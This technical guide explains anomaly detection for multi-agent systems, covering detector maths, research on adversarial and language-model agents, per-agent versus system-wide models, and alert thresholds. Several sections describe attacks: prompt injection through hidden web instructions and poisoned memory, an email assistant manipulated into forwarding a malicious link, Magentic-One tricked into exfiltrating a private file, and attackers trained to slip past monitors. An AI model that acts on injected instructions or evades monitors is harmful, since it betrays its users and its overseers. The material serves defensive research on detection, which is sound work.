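An **isolation forest** measures how easily random cuts separate a message from the others. Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou published the method in 2008. The program takes a random sample of orders, picks a column at random, and divides the orders at a random value between the lowest and highest in that column. It divides each part the same way until every order is alone. An order's path length is the number of cuts needed to isolate it. The program repeats this with new random cuts, perhaps 100 times, and averages each order's path lengths. An order with many similar neighbors takes more cuts to isolate than one that is far from the rest.

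The anomaly score is

score = 2^(−h / c(n))

where h is the order's average path length, n is the number of orders in each sample, and c(n) is the path length of an average order:

c(n) = 2 × (ln(n − 1) + 0.5772) − 2(n − 1)/n

For 256 orders, c(n) is about 10.2. An order with an average path length of 4 scores 2^(−4/10.2), or about 0.76, and one with an average path length equal to c(n) scores 0.5.

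The order for 300 units at 9:00 has a path length of about 4 if it is among the 256 in the sample. A cut between 110 and 290 units separates it from all the small orders, and a cut between 9:10 and 11:50 then separates it from the noon orders. Random cuts often miss these gaps, so isolating the order usually takes more than two cuts. If the program uses only past orders to make the cuts, it makes none to isolate the new order, which then stays with ordinary orders for longer and scores only about 0.6. The operator should therefore either include the new order in the sample or set a lower threshold.

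A **one-class support vector machine** draws a boundary around the normal messages. It scores a new order by its similarity to certain past orders, called support vectors, that lie on or outside the boundary:

score = sum of (weight × similarity) − cutoff, where similarity = exp(−γ × distance²)

Training sets the weights and the cutoff so that most past orders score above zero. A negative score means the new order is outside the boundary. The odd order is closest to the noon orders, which are three hours, or 1.22 standard deviations, away. With γ = 5, its similarity to them is exp(−5 × 1.22²), or about 0.0006, while two noon orders have a similarity of nearly 1. The odd order is therefore far outside the boundary.

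The operator has to choose γ, and a bad choice can make the model useless. With γ = 0.1, the boundary becomes one loose ring around all three groups, and an order for 170 units at noon would pass although the agent has never sent one like it. A second setting limits the share of training orders that may fall outside the boundary. Raising this limit makes the model less sensitive to bad orders in the training data but causes more false alarms.

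An **autoencoder** compresses each message and then rebuilds it. Here it might compress quantity and hour into a single number, which is enough to identify the group an order belongs to. Given 104 units at 9:05, it might return 100 units at 9:00. With the errors measured in standard deviations, the sum of their squares is about 0.003. Given 300 units at 9:00, it can only return something close to a normal order, such as 300 units at noon, and the sum is 1.5. The error is all in the hour column, so an investigator could start there, although the quantity may be what is wrong. If the compressed version holds too many numbers, the network can copy its input and will rebuild anomalies as accurately as normal orders.

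A **predictor** estimates the agent's next message or action from earlier ones. The anomaly score is the surprise, −ln(p), where p is the probability the predictor gave to what the agent did. Suppose that after the 15:00 order, the predictor gives a 98% chance that the next order will be for about 100 units and a 0.1% chance that it will be for about 300. An order for 100 has a surprise of 0.02, and an order for 300 has a surprise of 6.9. A predictor can also detect ordinary messages in the wrong sequence, which the other models can do only if the row includes columns about earlier messages.

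Surprise is always fairly high when an agent has many reasonable options. If the agent is equally likely to order any of five items, each has a surprise of 1.6. Dividing p by the probability of the most likely option before taking the logarithm solves this by making the result zero for all five.

### Training with and without labels

A one-class model needs past messages that are nearly all normal, while a supervised model also needs labeled anomalies, and they make different errors. Suppose the supplier has 50 labeled cases in which an intruder inflated the quantity. A supervised model trained on them may detect small increases that a one-class model would miss. But it may miss an order with a strange price, because price never distinguished good orders from bad ones in its training data. A one-class model can flag the strange price without having been trained on such an attack. However,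 it will also flag the first order for a new plant, and it will miss an intruder whose messages resemble the agent's usual ones.

A few labeled anomalies are useful even for a one-class model. The operator can leave them out of training and use them to choose the threshold and compare models.

### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

Much of the early research is on agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. These agents usually send each other lists of numbers that their neural networks have learned to produce, and the individual numbers have no fixed meaning such as "quantity".

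In *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) checked such messages against each other. In one experiment, six agents each observed a small part of the same picture and exchanged summaries to decide whether it showed an airplane or a car. The filter used a Gaussian process, a statistical model, to describe how closely the summaries should agree given the agents' positions. For each message, it compared three explanations: the message is true, it is a lie that describes a plausible scene, or it is a lie that describes an implausible one. The probability that the message was true became its weight in the group's decision.

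A dishonest agent trained to mislead the others without accounting for a possible filter raised the group's loss, a measure of error, by 578%, and the filter removed 99.7% of that increase. An agent trained against the filter raised the loss by 34%, and the filter removed only 15% of that increase. The filter uses one model for all the agents, which compares messages sent at the same moment and ignores each agent's past. It would suit several agents that report on the same warehouse, but it cannot learn what one buying agent usually orders.

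In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker to alter one agent's messages. They knew which messages were malicious, so they could label them and use supervised training to build a detector. All the agents share this detector, which flags suspicious messages, and a second network replaces each flagged message with an estimate of the original. In a simulated road junction, the attack reduced the success rate from 99.9% to 87.2%, and this defence raised it to 96.4%. In a hunting game, the attack cut the team's score by 33% to 40%, and the defence recovered most of the loss.

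Xue and colleagues then kept the filter fixed and let the attacker train against it. Scores in the hunting game fell again, by about 20% to 30%. Training the filter against a growing collection of attackers made it more robust, with gains of about 2% and 11% in the two versions of the game. Rebuilding a message makes sense when an approximate value is better than none. A supplier should not guess how many cartridges an agent meant to order, so it is better to hold the message and ask.

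*Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) gives the clearest example of separate models. Each agent uses its own observations to predict every other agent's next action, with a separate neural network for each. It divides the predicted probability of the actual action by that of the most likely action, takes the logarithm, and averages the results over recent steps. If the average falls below a threshold, the agent raises a flag. The method monitors actions, not messages, but the same calculation would work for the fields of an order.

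In four game settings, the detector's AUROC ranged from 0.979 to 1 against an attacker who controlled one agent's actions and tried to do as much damage as possible. It ranged from 0.873 to 0.999 when the attacker distorted what the agent observed. In a battle game of up to 150 steps, the detector caught both attacks in fewer than 10 steps on average, with almost no false alarms.

Kazari and colleagues also trained attackers that knew the detector's scores. In most games, an attacker had to behave so normally to avoid detection that it did little harm. In a game about collecting food, however, one attack did as much damage as the worst known attack but was detected only about 20% of the time. The researchers suggest that the agents' observations may have had too little in common, or that the task may have required such precise cooperation that a small change could ruin it. An intruder could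 similarly harm a factory by making the buying agent order the right parts a day late.

*Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) describes a later version that handles actions made up of several numbers, which makes it more relevant to quantities and prices. The network predicts a bell curve for each number and the correlations between the numbers. The score is −½ times the squared Mahalanobis distance between the prediction and the actual action. If the predictions are right, the average score for an action with d numbers is −d/2, whatever the agent is doing. A CUSUM can therefore check for a lasting change in the score even though normal behavior keeps changing. For two numbers, the average is −1 and the standard deviation is 1. The earlier example of a large order after a short wait, with a distance of 8.9, would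 score about −40.

The correlations made detection much more accurate. When an attacker chose random actions in a task where robots carry a load together, the AUROC was 0.99 with correlations and 0.73 without them. Small changes to normal actions were harder to detect. In a game where pistons move a ball, the AUROC for this kind of attack was 0.581, but the attack reduced the team's reward by only 6%.

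*BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) applied an isolation forest to simulated traffic lights, each controlled by an agent that had learned which neighbors' information to use. Murimi sorted traffic conditions into eight types and recorded how each agent moved from one combination of condition and action to the next. Each agent's data became one row, with columns for the variety of its actions, how often it chose its most common action, and how much it relied on its neighbors. A single forest scored all the rows, so it compared each agent with the others instead of with its own past.

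The detector's results depended heavily on the attack. With 100 lights, its average AUROC was 0.905 when attacked lights always showed the same phase and 0.889 when they coordinated on one phase, but only 0.571 when the attacker reversed the reported queue lengths and 0.541 when the attacker added random noise. A simple standard score on the observations did better on those last two attacks, scoring 0.628 and 0.607. With 25 lights, the detector averaged 0.581 across all attacks, not much better than guessing, probably because 25 rows give a forest little to learn from, especially when up to 30% of them come from attacked lights.

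### Language-model agents

One of the agents that Liu and colleagues used to test TraceAegis handles procurement requests, a job close to the buying agent's. TraceAegis builds a separate profile for each agent from that agent's normal runs. It learns the usual sequences of tool calls, then uses a language model to work out which inputs go with which actions. For the clinic agent, for example, it might learn that knee or arm pain leads to orthopedics. A new run has to match both a known sequence and the conditions that go with it.

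The conditions catch odd combinations of ordinary steps. In one test, the procurement agent sent a request for a supplier audit to the equipment division instead of the division that handles services. The agent regularly uses both divisions. The language model GPT-OSS-120B caught 130 of 150 anomalies of this general kind with the learned profile, but only 13 without it. With the profile, it also caught all 150 runs that had an unfamiliar sequence. The smaller Gemma-3-27B caught only 64 of the 150 odd combinations with the same method.

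The scores for GPT-OSS-120B imply that the program also flagged about 6% of normal procurement runs. If one run in 100 were anomalous, only about one flag in seven would be correct. In a more realistic test at a technology company, the method caught 132 of 140 altered sequences. In one of them, an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities wrote its report before it had finished its checks. But the learned conditions mostly concern categories, so a request for ten times the usual quantity would probably pass if it went to the right division. The operator would still need a numerical baseline to catch it.

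**Reading the model's activations.** *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, July 2026) presents a detector that uses a language model's activations instead of its messages. At the end of each response, it records the activations in the model's last layer as a vector, a long list of numbers. It scales each vector to the same length and averages the vectors from normal runs to get a prototype. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and the anomaly score is one minus the cosine similarity between a new vector and the prototype. The detector flags scores above 0.12.

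Tests of the detector covered disguised instructions, false tool results and false information in an agent's memory. Its F1 was 0.92 to 0.95 on all five datasets, with false-positive rates of 4% to 7%. G-Safeguard, a supervised method that analyzes the messages and who sends them to whom, had an F1 of 0.69 to 0.74 when the agents worked in fixed rounds and 0.41 to 0.46 when each agent worked at its own pace. Computing the new detector's score added only about 0.2% to the model's running time.

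All agents that run on the same language model share this detector, because they have the same prototype. In practice the detector also needs labels, since Xu and colleagues chose the threshold to balance false alarms against missed attacks. They leave it to future work to address attackers who gradually shift the activations.

The biggest restriction is that the detector needs access to the model's internals. A company that runs its buying agent on an open-weight model has this access, but one that uses a closed model through an online service usually does not. The supplier cannot use the method because it receives only the orders.

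### Data, cost and agents with few messages

The amount of normal data varies enormously between these detectors:

| Detector | Separate model for | Normal data used |
|---|---|---|
| Kazari and colleagues (2023) | Each pair of observing and observed agents | 20,000 games |
| Kazari and colleagues (2025) | Each pair, or each observed agent | 5,000 to 20,000 games |
| Murimi | None, one model for all agents | One row for each of 25 or 100 agents, including attacked ones |
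| Liu and colleagues | Each agent | 1,300 runs per agent, including those used for testing |
| Xu and colleagues | Each language model | 50 to 100 runs |

The neural networks need far more data than the prototype, which is only an average, because they have to learn how behavior depends on the situation. In tests with 5 to 100 normal runs, the prototype's F1 rose sharply up to 20 runs and leveled off at around 50. The operator needs a similar number of new runs when the agent's work changes.

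At three orders a day, the buying agent would take about 17 working weeks to produce the 256 orders for an isolation forest. Producing even 20,000 orders to train a neural network would take more than 25 years. The first model to try on structured orders is therefore an isolation forest or a one-class support vector machine with a few well-chosen columns. A neural predictor makes more sense for agents that exchange thousands of messages a day or can practice in a simulator.

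Training many small models takes little compute, but training many neural networks can take a lot. If every agent has a separate predictor for every other agent, 10 agents need 90 predictors and 100 agents need 9,900. Kazari and colleagues instead trained one predictor for each observed agent and shared it among all its observers, which reduces the totals to 10 and 100. Sharing changed the AUROC by at most 0.002 for the most damaging attack. For random actions, the AUROC fell by 0.026 in one game and rose by 0.036 in another. Sharing works only if the observers receive similar information. A central recorder with access to every message also needs only one model per sender, without this restriction.

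Maintaining the models may cost more than the computing. Each model needs its own threshold and needs retesting whenever its agent receives a new prompt or language model. An operator with 1,000 agents may reasonably train separate models only for those that can spend money or change important records.

For an agent with few messages, fixed rules and a robust score on one or two fields are a better start than a trained model. If the agent runs on a language model, the operator can also generate data by running it on tasks in a test environment, as Liu and colleagues did to collect their normal runs. The tasks need to resemble the agent's real work, including its rare jobs, or a model trained on the data will flag legitimate messages once the agent is in use.

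Another option is to train a shared model on similar agents and adjust its scores for each one. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a formula that would work here, although its own model is not shared and learns from the behavior of the agent it monitors. The formula subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, so the same departure counts for more in an agent that behaves consistently. Suppose a shared isolation forest gives two buying agents an average score of 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for one and 0.08 for the other. A message that scores 0.55 is five standard deviations above average for the first agent but only 1.25 for the second. The adjustment needs just two numbers per agent, which an operator can estimate from a few dozen messages. It cannot make up for a shared model that ignores the columns in which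 an agent is unusual. Experiments on energy agents have compared shared and separate models.

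## Choosing between a model per agent, per group and for the whole system

Suppose the supplier receives orders from 20 buying agents. It could train one model for each agent, one model for all 20, or one for each group of similar agents, such as those that buy for hospitals and those that buy for factories.

A per-agent model works well for detecting a change in one agent's habits, such as an order for 100 cartridges from an agent that always orders five. A system-wide model that ignores the sender would not flag that order, because it resembles thousands of normal ones. Adding the sender as a column should help, but the model then has to learn the habits of 20 agents at once.

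A system-wide model has about 20 times as much data as a per-agent model, can score a new agent's first message, and can learn how one agent's messages relate to another's. A group model is a compromise, with more data than a per-agent model and less variety to learn than a system-wide one, provided the agents in the group behave alike.

The choice may depend more on privacy or maintenance than on accuracy. If privacy rules keep message content with each agent, a central model has to work from metadata. In a system of 20 agents, a change to any one of them can make a system-wide model out of date, while the per-agent models for the other 19 may still work.

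The most direct comparisons of these options come from energy-control agents, which exchange power values and don't run on language models.

### Needless negotiations between battery agents

In the battery experiment described earlier, Frost and colleagues made one agent open unnecessary negotiations either every minute or every 15 minutes. The agent requested half of the maximum available power each time. The normal data contained about 1.2 million messages, of which about 92,000 started a negotiation.

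The researchers compared four detectors: an isolation forest, a support vector machine, an autoencoder and a graph deviation network, which is a neural network that learns which series of measurements are related and predicts each from the others. They trained each detector once on all agents' messages and once on only the manipulated agent's messages. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Detector | Every minute, per-agent | Every minute, system-wide | Every 15 minutes, per-agent | Every 15 minutes, system-wide |
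|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Isolation forest | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Support vector machine | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Autoencoder | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Graph deviation network | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

(One of the figures for the system-wide support vector machine must be a misprint. Its published precision of 1.0 and recall of 0.08 imply an F1 of 0.15, which is still very poor.)

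All four detectors did better with one agent's data when requests came every minute, and with the whole system's data when requests came every 15 minutes. The autoencoder had the best per-agent result, finding every anomaly with a precision of 0.79. The graph deviation network had the best system-wide result, with a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.89.

The one-minute result arises because battery agents start negotiations only when they have a scheduling problem, and the researchers had chosen an agent that rarely does, so one request a minute is very unusual for it. Across the whole system, 92,000 negotiations in 18 days (the average length of the recordings) would be about 3.6 a minute, so one more a minute is much harder to notice.

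At 15-minute intervals, three of the four per-agent models found every anomaly, but at least half of their flags were wrong. The agent's genuine negotiations are irregular, with long gaps between them, so its own history gives little basis for telling a needless request from a genuine one. Frost and colleagues suggest that a model trained on data from all the agents learns more about when negotiations normally start.

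This second explanation is less convincing, because if an extra request every minute is hard to find among all the others, one every 15 minutes should be even harder. The two recordings also differed in other ways. The one-minute requests were for power about 34 minutes ahead, and the 15-minute requests were for about two and a half hours ahead. In the one-minute recording, the manipulation caused more than half of all messages. The researchers labeled the needless requests as anomalies, including copies that other agents forwarded, but labeled the replies as normal because replying is correct behavior. A system-wide detector therefore had to separate the requests from many replies that were just as unusual. With only one recording at each frequency, we can't tell which of these differences caused the reversal.

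The system-wide detectors did best with only the sender and time of each message. Adding the content did not help, so a central detector for this sort of anomaly may work even if the agents encrypt their messages. The per-agent isolation forest and autoencoder did best with the sender, time, message type and receiver.

### False power values

Frost and Nieße simulated a neighborhood energy community in which agents for wind turbines, solar panels, batteries and households negotiate how much power each will supply or use. They tested an attack on the content of messages, in which one wind agent sent false power values. They had 540,000 messages from normal operation and 60,000 from the attack, about 1% of them anomalous. Their detector was an autoencoder built on the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models.

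They ran the detector on four sets of messages, from the manipulated agent, all wind agents, a random mix of agents, and the whole system. For each set, they tried the four levels of information defined earlier, using the device's technical power limits as the extra data at level 4. The F1 scores were as follows.

| Messages used | Level 1: sender and time | Level 2: delays and traffic added | Level 3: content added | Level 4: power limits added |
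|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Manipulated agent only | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| All wind agents | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Random group | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Whole system | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Message content made by far the biggest difference, and no model did well without it. With content, the per-agent model was clearly the best. Adding the power limits raised its recall from 0.80 to 0.89, while its precision stayed at 0.91.

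With all the information available, the wind group's shared model had a precision of 0.92 but missed nearly half of the anomalies. This result is more surprising, because wind agents face similar conditions and might be expected to benefit from a shared model. The model possibly missed so many because a false value from one turbine can be an ordinary value for another. The random group did about equally well, so grouping similar devices brought no advantage here.

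The system-wide model could use the sender's identity, so it could in principle have learned the wind agent's message patterns, but it performed much worse than a model trained only on that agent. The per-agent model also had plenty of data, though. If the community had 20 agents, as it did in later experiments, the 540,000 messages average 27,000 per agent. A buying agent that sends three orders a day would need about 25 years to produce that many.

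### Larger changes and more predictable agents

Later experiments repeated the test with three types of agent: a generator, a household load and a storage unit. They also varied the size of the false values, which were up to 20 times the true value in small manipulations, 40 to 60 times in medium ones and 80 to 100 times in large ones. Each test had more than 40,000 messages, of which 0.2% to 0.7% were anomalous. The table gives the best results for each case, nearly all of them from per-agent models with access to content.

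| Manipulated agent | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | F1 at most 0.47 | Precision, recall and F1 above 0.88 | Precision, recall and F1 above 0.8 |
| Household load | F1 below 0.3 | Precision, recall and F1 above 0.42 | Precision, recall and F1 above 0.8 |
| Storage unit | F1 of 0.48 | Unsatisfactory | Precision below 0.3 |

A range check can miss a large relative change when the original value is close to zero. It would stop the buying agent if the agent multiplied its usual order by 20 and asked for 2,000 cartridges. But wind units often have almost no power available, and the normal data included values of 0.001 kilowatt-hours for a device rated at 0.1 megawatts. Multiplying that by 100 gives 0.1 kilowatt-hours, which is still well within the normal range because the same device at full power produces 25 kilowatt-hours in a quarter of an hour. The small manipulations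 included a factor of 20, but also factors close to 1, which barely change the value.

Larger changes were usually easier to find, but when the generator sent false values, the system-wide and group models did better on medium manipulations than on large ones. This is probably because the honest agents adjust their own schedules to fit the false value. A very large false value pushes them into schedules that never occur in normal operation, so their messages look anomalous too. A model of the manipulated agent alone does not process those messages, which may partly explain its advantage.

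Every detector failed on the storage units. These units can both supply and absorb power, so their values cover a wider range, and the simulation chose their feasible schedules with a lot of randomness. Nearly any value could therefore be normal, which made false values hard to distinguish. In an earlier study of battery agents, detection of false values reached precision, recall and F1 scores all above 0.8. That study used real data in preparation for a field trial, and its batteries had more regular targets. The failure may therefore be due more to this simulation than to batteries in general.

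All of these experiments probably make detection look somewhat easier than it would be in practice. The later ones chose the best combination of columns separately for each dataset, which an operator facing an unknown attack cannot do. The researchers also knew which agent they had manipulated and tested the per-agent model on that agent alone. An operator has to run a model for every agent, including the 19 that are behaving normally, and each model can raise false alarms.

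The later experiments partly allowed for this by adding normal data to the per-agent tests, which kept anomalies about as rare as in the whole system. The resulting precision is a fair estimate for a full set of per-agent models only if the models for the other 19 agents raise false alarms at the same rate. Suppose 20 agents send 2,000 messages each, and 200 messages from one of them are false. If the models catch 160 of these and flag 0.04% of normal messages, there are about 16 false alarms and the precision is 0.91. If five of the other agents are storage units whose models flag 1% of their normal messages, false alarms rise to about 112 and precision falls to 0.59.

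### Comparing language-model agents with each other

Detectors for language-model agents often represent a system as a graph. Each agent is a node, and an edge connects two agents if one sends messages to the other. The detector can then compare an agent with its neighbors, or with all the other agents in the same conversation, so it doesn't need a history for that agent.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, present a detector called XG-Guard that compares each agent with the theme of the conversation. Suppose eight agents are discussing which cartridge to buy. Seven compare prices and flow rates, while the eighth urges the others to trust a forged test report. XG-Guard scores them as follows:

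1. It computes a text embedding for each agent's whole response and another for each token in the response.
2. A graph neural network mixes in information from the agents whose messages each agent receives. XG-Guard then adds the agent's own embedding back, so that its neighbors' text does not drown it out.
3. It averages the results over all eight agents. This average represents the theme.
4. It measures how far each agent is from the theme, once for the whole response and once for the tokens.

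The token scores are there because an attack may occupy only a few words in a long and otherwise harmless response. After putting both scores on the same scale, XG-Guard combines them:

anomaly score = response score + c × token score

Here c is the covariance of the two scores, which is positive when they tend to rank the agents in the same order and negative when they disagree. An agent with a response score of 2 and a token score of 1 gets 2.8 if c is 0.8 and 1.2 if c is −0.8. The scores can disagree when a few suspicious words pull the average of the tokens toward the attacker, which makes the honest agents look odd. A negative c corrects for this. Simply averaging the two scores instead lowered the AUROC for one set of attacks through tools from 0.996 to 0.483, slightly worse than guessing.

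XG-Guard trains only on normal conversations. It learns to place each agent close to the theme of its own conversation and far from the theme of a different one. In effect, it uses changes of subject in place of examples of attacks.

Pan and colleagues tested XG-Guard on six datasets with manipulated prompts, tools or memories, arranging the agents for each dataset as a chain, a tree, a star and a random network. XG-Guard's AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.996 over the 24 combinations. BlindGuard, an earlier detector that also needs no labeled attacks, ranged from 0.56 to 0.94. The supervised G-Safeguard ranged from 0.95 to 1. These figures may not carry over to other systems, since G-Safeguard did much worse in Xu and colleagues' tests.

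Isolating the flagged agents reduced the share of agents that behaved maliciously or incorrectly after three rounds. In a chain of agents attacked through their tools, the share was 46% without a defense and 9% with XG-Guard. In a chain with manipulated prompts and common-sense questions, it fell only from 43% to 22%. Much of that 22% is probably ordinary mistakes, because the share was still 20% with G-Safeguard, which ranked the agents perfectly in the same test.

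In these tests, XG-Guard always flagged the three agents with the highest scores. In a conversation without an attacker, it would therefore flag three honest agents, and with four attackers it would miss at least one. An operator would need a threshold that lets the detector flag no agents.

Comparing an agent with its group also depends on most of the group being honest. Suppose an honest response is 0 and a false one is 1. If three out of four agents are dishonest, the average is 0.75 and the honest agent is the farthest from it. For the same reason, the method may flag an agent that correctly points out everyone else's mistake.

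It may also miss false numbers in messages that stay on the subject. XG-Guard did well on math problems, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, but the attackers there had instructions to mislead the group, and their wording may have made them easier to detect. Changing only the quantity in an order, from 100 to 130, barely alters the message's text embedding.

XG-Guard can highlight the tokens that contributed most to a score. In one example, it marked the words "should be accepted as accurate", which would help an investigator. It sometimes also marked punctuation.

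### One model for a whole run

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system-wide detector for language-model agents that does not use a graph. It scores a complete run, such as three agents planning a trip together. One autoencoder processes 35 measurements of each agent's work, including running time, token counts and failed tool calls. A second processes embeddings of the text the language models produce. A third takes the compressed data from the first two and tries to rebuild it, and its error is the anomaly score.

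The researchers collected over 2,000 normal runs for each application. Their main tests covered seven kinds of failure, including made-up facts, biased answers and several attacks, with 100 normal and 100 anomalous runs for each. On average, the combined detector had a recall of 0.77, a precision of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.75. Its false-positive rate was 0.27, which is far too high for most uses. If only 1% of runs were anomalous, about one flag in 35 would be correct. Using a language model to review the flagged runs removed about 60% of the false alarms, but roughly one normal run in ten would still be flagged.

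F1 varied widely between attacks. It was 0.94 for web pages with hidden instructions that sent an agent from link to link, an attack that changes both the run's length and its text. For false information planted in a database, the text autoencoder alone reached 0.71, but adding measurements of running time and tool use lowered the score to 0.54 because the attack barely affected those measurements. A version that merged the text and measurements before compressing them reached 0.75.

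A language model used as a judge was better than LumiMAS at detecting biased answers, with an F1 of 0.91 compared with 0.66, but worse at detecting made-up facts, with 0.33 compared with 0.73. The autoencoders took an average of 0.06 seconds per decision, while the fastest approach based on a language model took more than eight seconds.

LumiMAS also shows that giving agents a new tool can make a system-wide model out of date. When Solomon and colleagues reworded the description of one agent in the trip planner without changing its meaning, the false-positive rate rose only from 0.25 to 0.27. When they gave the agents a new tool for checking the weather, it rose to 0.89. With per-agent models, the operator would also need to retrain the models for agents that started using the tool, but might not need to retrain the others. Retraining LumiMAS takes only a little over an hour on an ordinary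 processor, once the operator has collected new normal runs.

A score for the whole run does not identify which agent caused an anomaly. LumiMAS uses a language model to trace the anomaly back to the first agent that behaved abnormally. A per-agent detector immediately flags an agent to investigate first, although that agent may only be passing on another agent's mistake.

### Patterns spread across several agents

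A per-agent model can't detect an anomaly that exists only in the relationship between agents. Suppose ten plants each have a buying agent that orders an average of 100 cartridges a week, with a standard deviation of 10. One week, all ten agents order 110. Each order is one standard deviation above average, so the ten per-agent models won't flag any of them.

If the agents' orders are normally independent, the total has an average of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 10 × √10, or about 32. The actual total of 1,100 is 3.2 standard deviations above average, enough to justify a check. The evidence is weaker if the orders normally rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of agents, the standard deviation of the total is about 74, and 1,100 is only 1.3 standard deviations above average.

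Two agents can also contradict each other. If the supplier's agent reports shipping 100 cartridges and the warehouse's agent reports receiving 60, each message may be ordinary for its sender. A detector has to compare the two messages to find that 40 cartridges are missing.

The sequence of messages can be the anomaly as well. He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent*, describe a monitor for attacks that pass through several language-model agents. (It is unrelated to Gosmar and Dahl's prototype and to Microsoft Sentinel.) Its graph includes tools as well as agents, and it checks three things:

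- **Nodes:** whether each agent or tool keeps to its role and permissions.
- **Edges:** whether a message or tool call contains hostile instructions or bypasses a control.
- **Paths:** whether a chain of steps matches a known attack, even if every step looks harmless.

Before the system starts, a language model reads the agents' descriptions and proposes a list of normal and dangerous paths, and security experts correct the list. If a path looks dangerous while the agents are running, the monitor rechecks its nodes and edges with stricter settings. If it still finds nothing wrong, it refers the decision to a person.

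He and colleagues tried this on an email assistant with three agents, which classify, summarize and answer messages. In one attack, a routine-looking email asks the assistant to forward a malicious link. The classifying agent marks the email as low priority and suitable for an automatic reply, and the answering agent then forwards the link from the user's account. In a second attack, a stranger asks what the user is doing, and the assistant checks the calendar and replies that the user is at dinner.

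The other case used Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents from Microsoft. A text file contained a false error message stating that the file could only be read by running it as a program. The file-reading agent passed this on, the coordinating agent accepted it, and the code-running agent asked the user to confirm, which the user did. The program then copied a private file to an outside server.

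SentinelAgent detected the attacks in both systems, but He and colleagues report no recall or false-positive rate. They created the email runs themselves, so the cases illustrate the method but do not measure how well it would work on unfamiliar attacks. The email attacks also followed routes that legitimate messages use, so the monitor had to examine the content as well as the path. The monitor relies on a language model, which can itself make mistakes or be manipulated by hostile text.

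### Combining two levels

Frost and Nieße propose placing a local observer at each agent to read message content and adding a central observer that receives only metadata. Both observers report to a controller.

This division fits Frost and Nieße's results. The detector found false values only when it had the messages' content, and it did best when it used messages from a single agent. A system-wide model could find the needless negotiations that came every 15 minutes from sender and time alone. The design leaves out group models because they did no better than the others and because sharing data between neighboring observers would add traffic and delays. They suggest that the controller could use ensemble learning, which combines the results of several models, but they did not test the two levels together.

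Two observers also produce more false alarms than one. If each flags 1% of normal messages and their errors are independent, the controller receives alerts for nearly 2% of those messages.

The design would also miss a case where the ten buying agents all order 110 cartridges, because no local observer would flag its own agent's order and the central observer cannot read the quantities. To fix this, each local observer could report the standard score of every order, flagged or not. The central observer can then add the ten scores and divide by √10, which gives the same 3.2 standard deviations as before without revealing any quantities. As with the total, this needs an adjustment if the plants' orders normally rise and fall together.

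Some failures can be detected without a learned model. If a battery agent normally reports its state every 15 minutes and then stops, a timer is enough to detect the failure. A timer is also enough to detect a message delay far outside the normal range.

The two levels don't have to use the same kind of model. For buying agents that send few orders, the local observer could be a robust score on quantity and price. The central observer receives metadata from all the agents, so it will have enough data for a learned model much sooner than any local observer. An operator who can run only one level should base the choice on the most likely harm. Detecting a false quantity or price requires a per-agent model with access to message content, while a flood of messages from a busy agent may be easier to find in the traffic of the whole system.

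## Setting thresholds and combining checks

An operator who runs several detectors has to decide what score is high enough for someone to review a message, and what to do when one detector flags a message and another passes it. Both decisions depend on how rare anomalies are.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a group of agents sends 10,000 messages a day, and 10 of those messages are anomalous. A detector with a recall of 90% flags 9 of the 10. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 normal messages. Staff receive about 109 alerts, of which only 9, or about 8%, are correct.

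The general formula is

precision = a × recall / [a × recall + (1 − a) × false-positive rate]

where a is the share of all messages that are anomalous, here 0.001. The table applies it to other detectors on the same day's messages.

| Recall | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100% | 1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
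| 50% | 0.1% | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

Even perfect recall hardly improves precision, because there are only 10 anomalies to find. Lowering the false-positive rate improves it much more. A detector that catches half the anomalies with a false-positive rate of 0.1% is four times as precise as one that catches 90% with a rate of 1%.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about attacks on computers. In his example, a small network produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, only two-thirds of its alerts are correct when the false-positive rate is one in 100,000. He also cites studies of people who supervise power stations, mills and ships. They suggest that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the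 time half its alerts are false.

Detectors have improved slowly since then. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that most false-positive rates were around one in 100. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large security operation, where only about one alert in 10,000 was linked to a true attack.

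Operators also have to calculate the false-positive rate for the unit their staff review, such as a message or a whole task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a 5% rate per message can become a much higher rate per task. If a task takes ten messages and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Without independence, it can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. An operator whose staff review whole tasks should therefore set the threshold using the highest score from each normal task.

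### Choosing a threshold from capacity or cost

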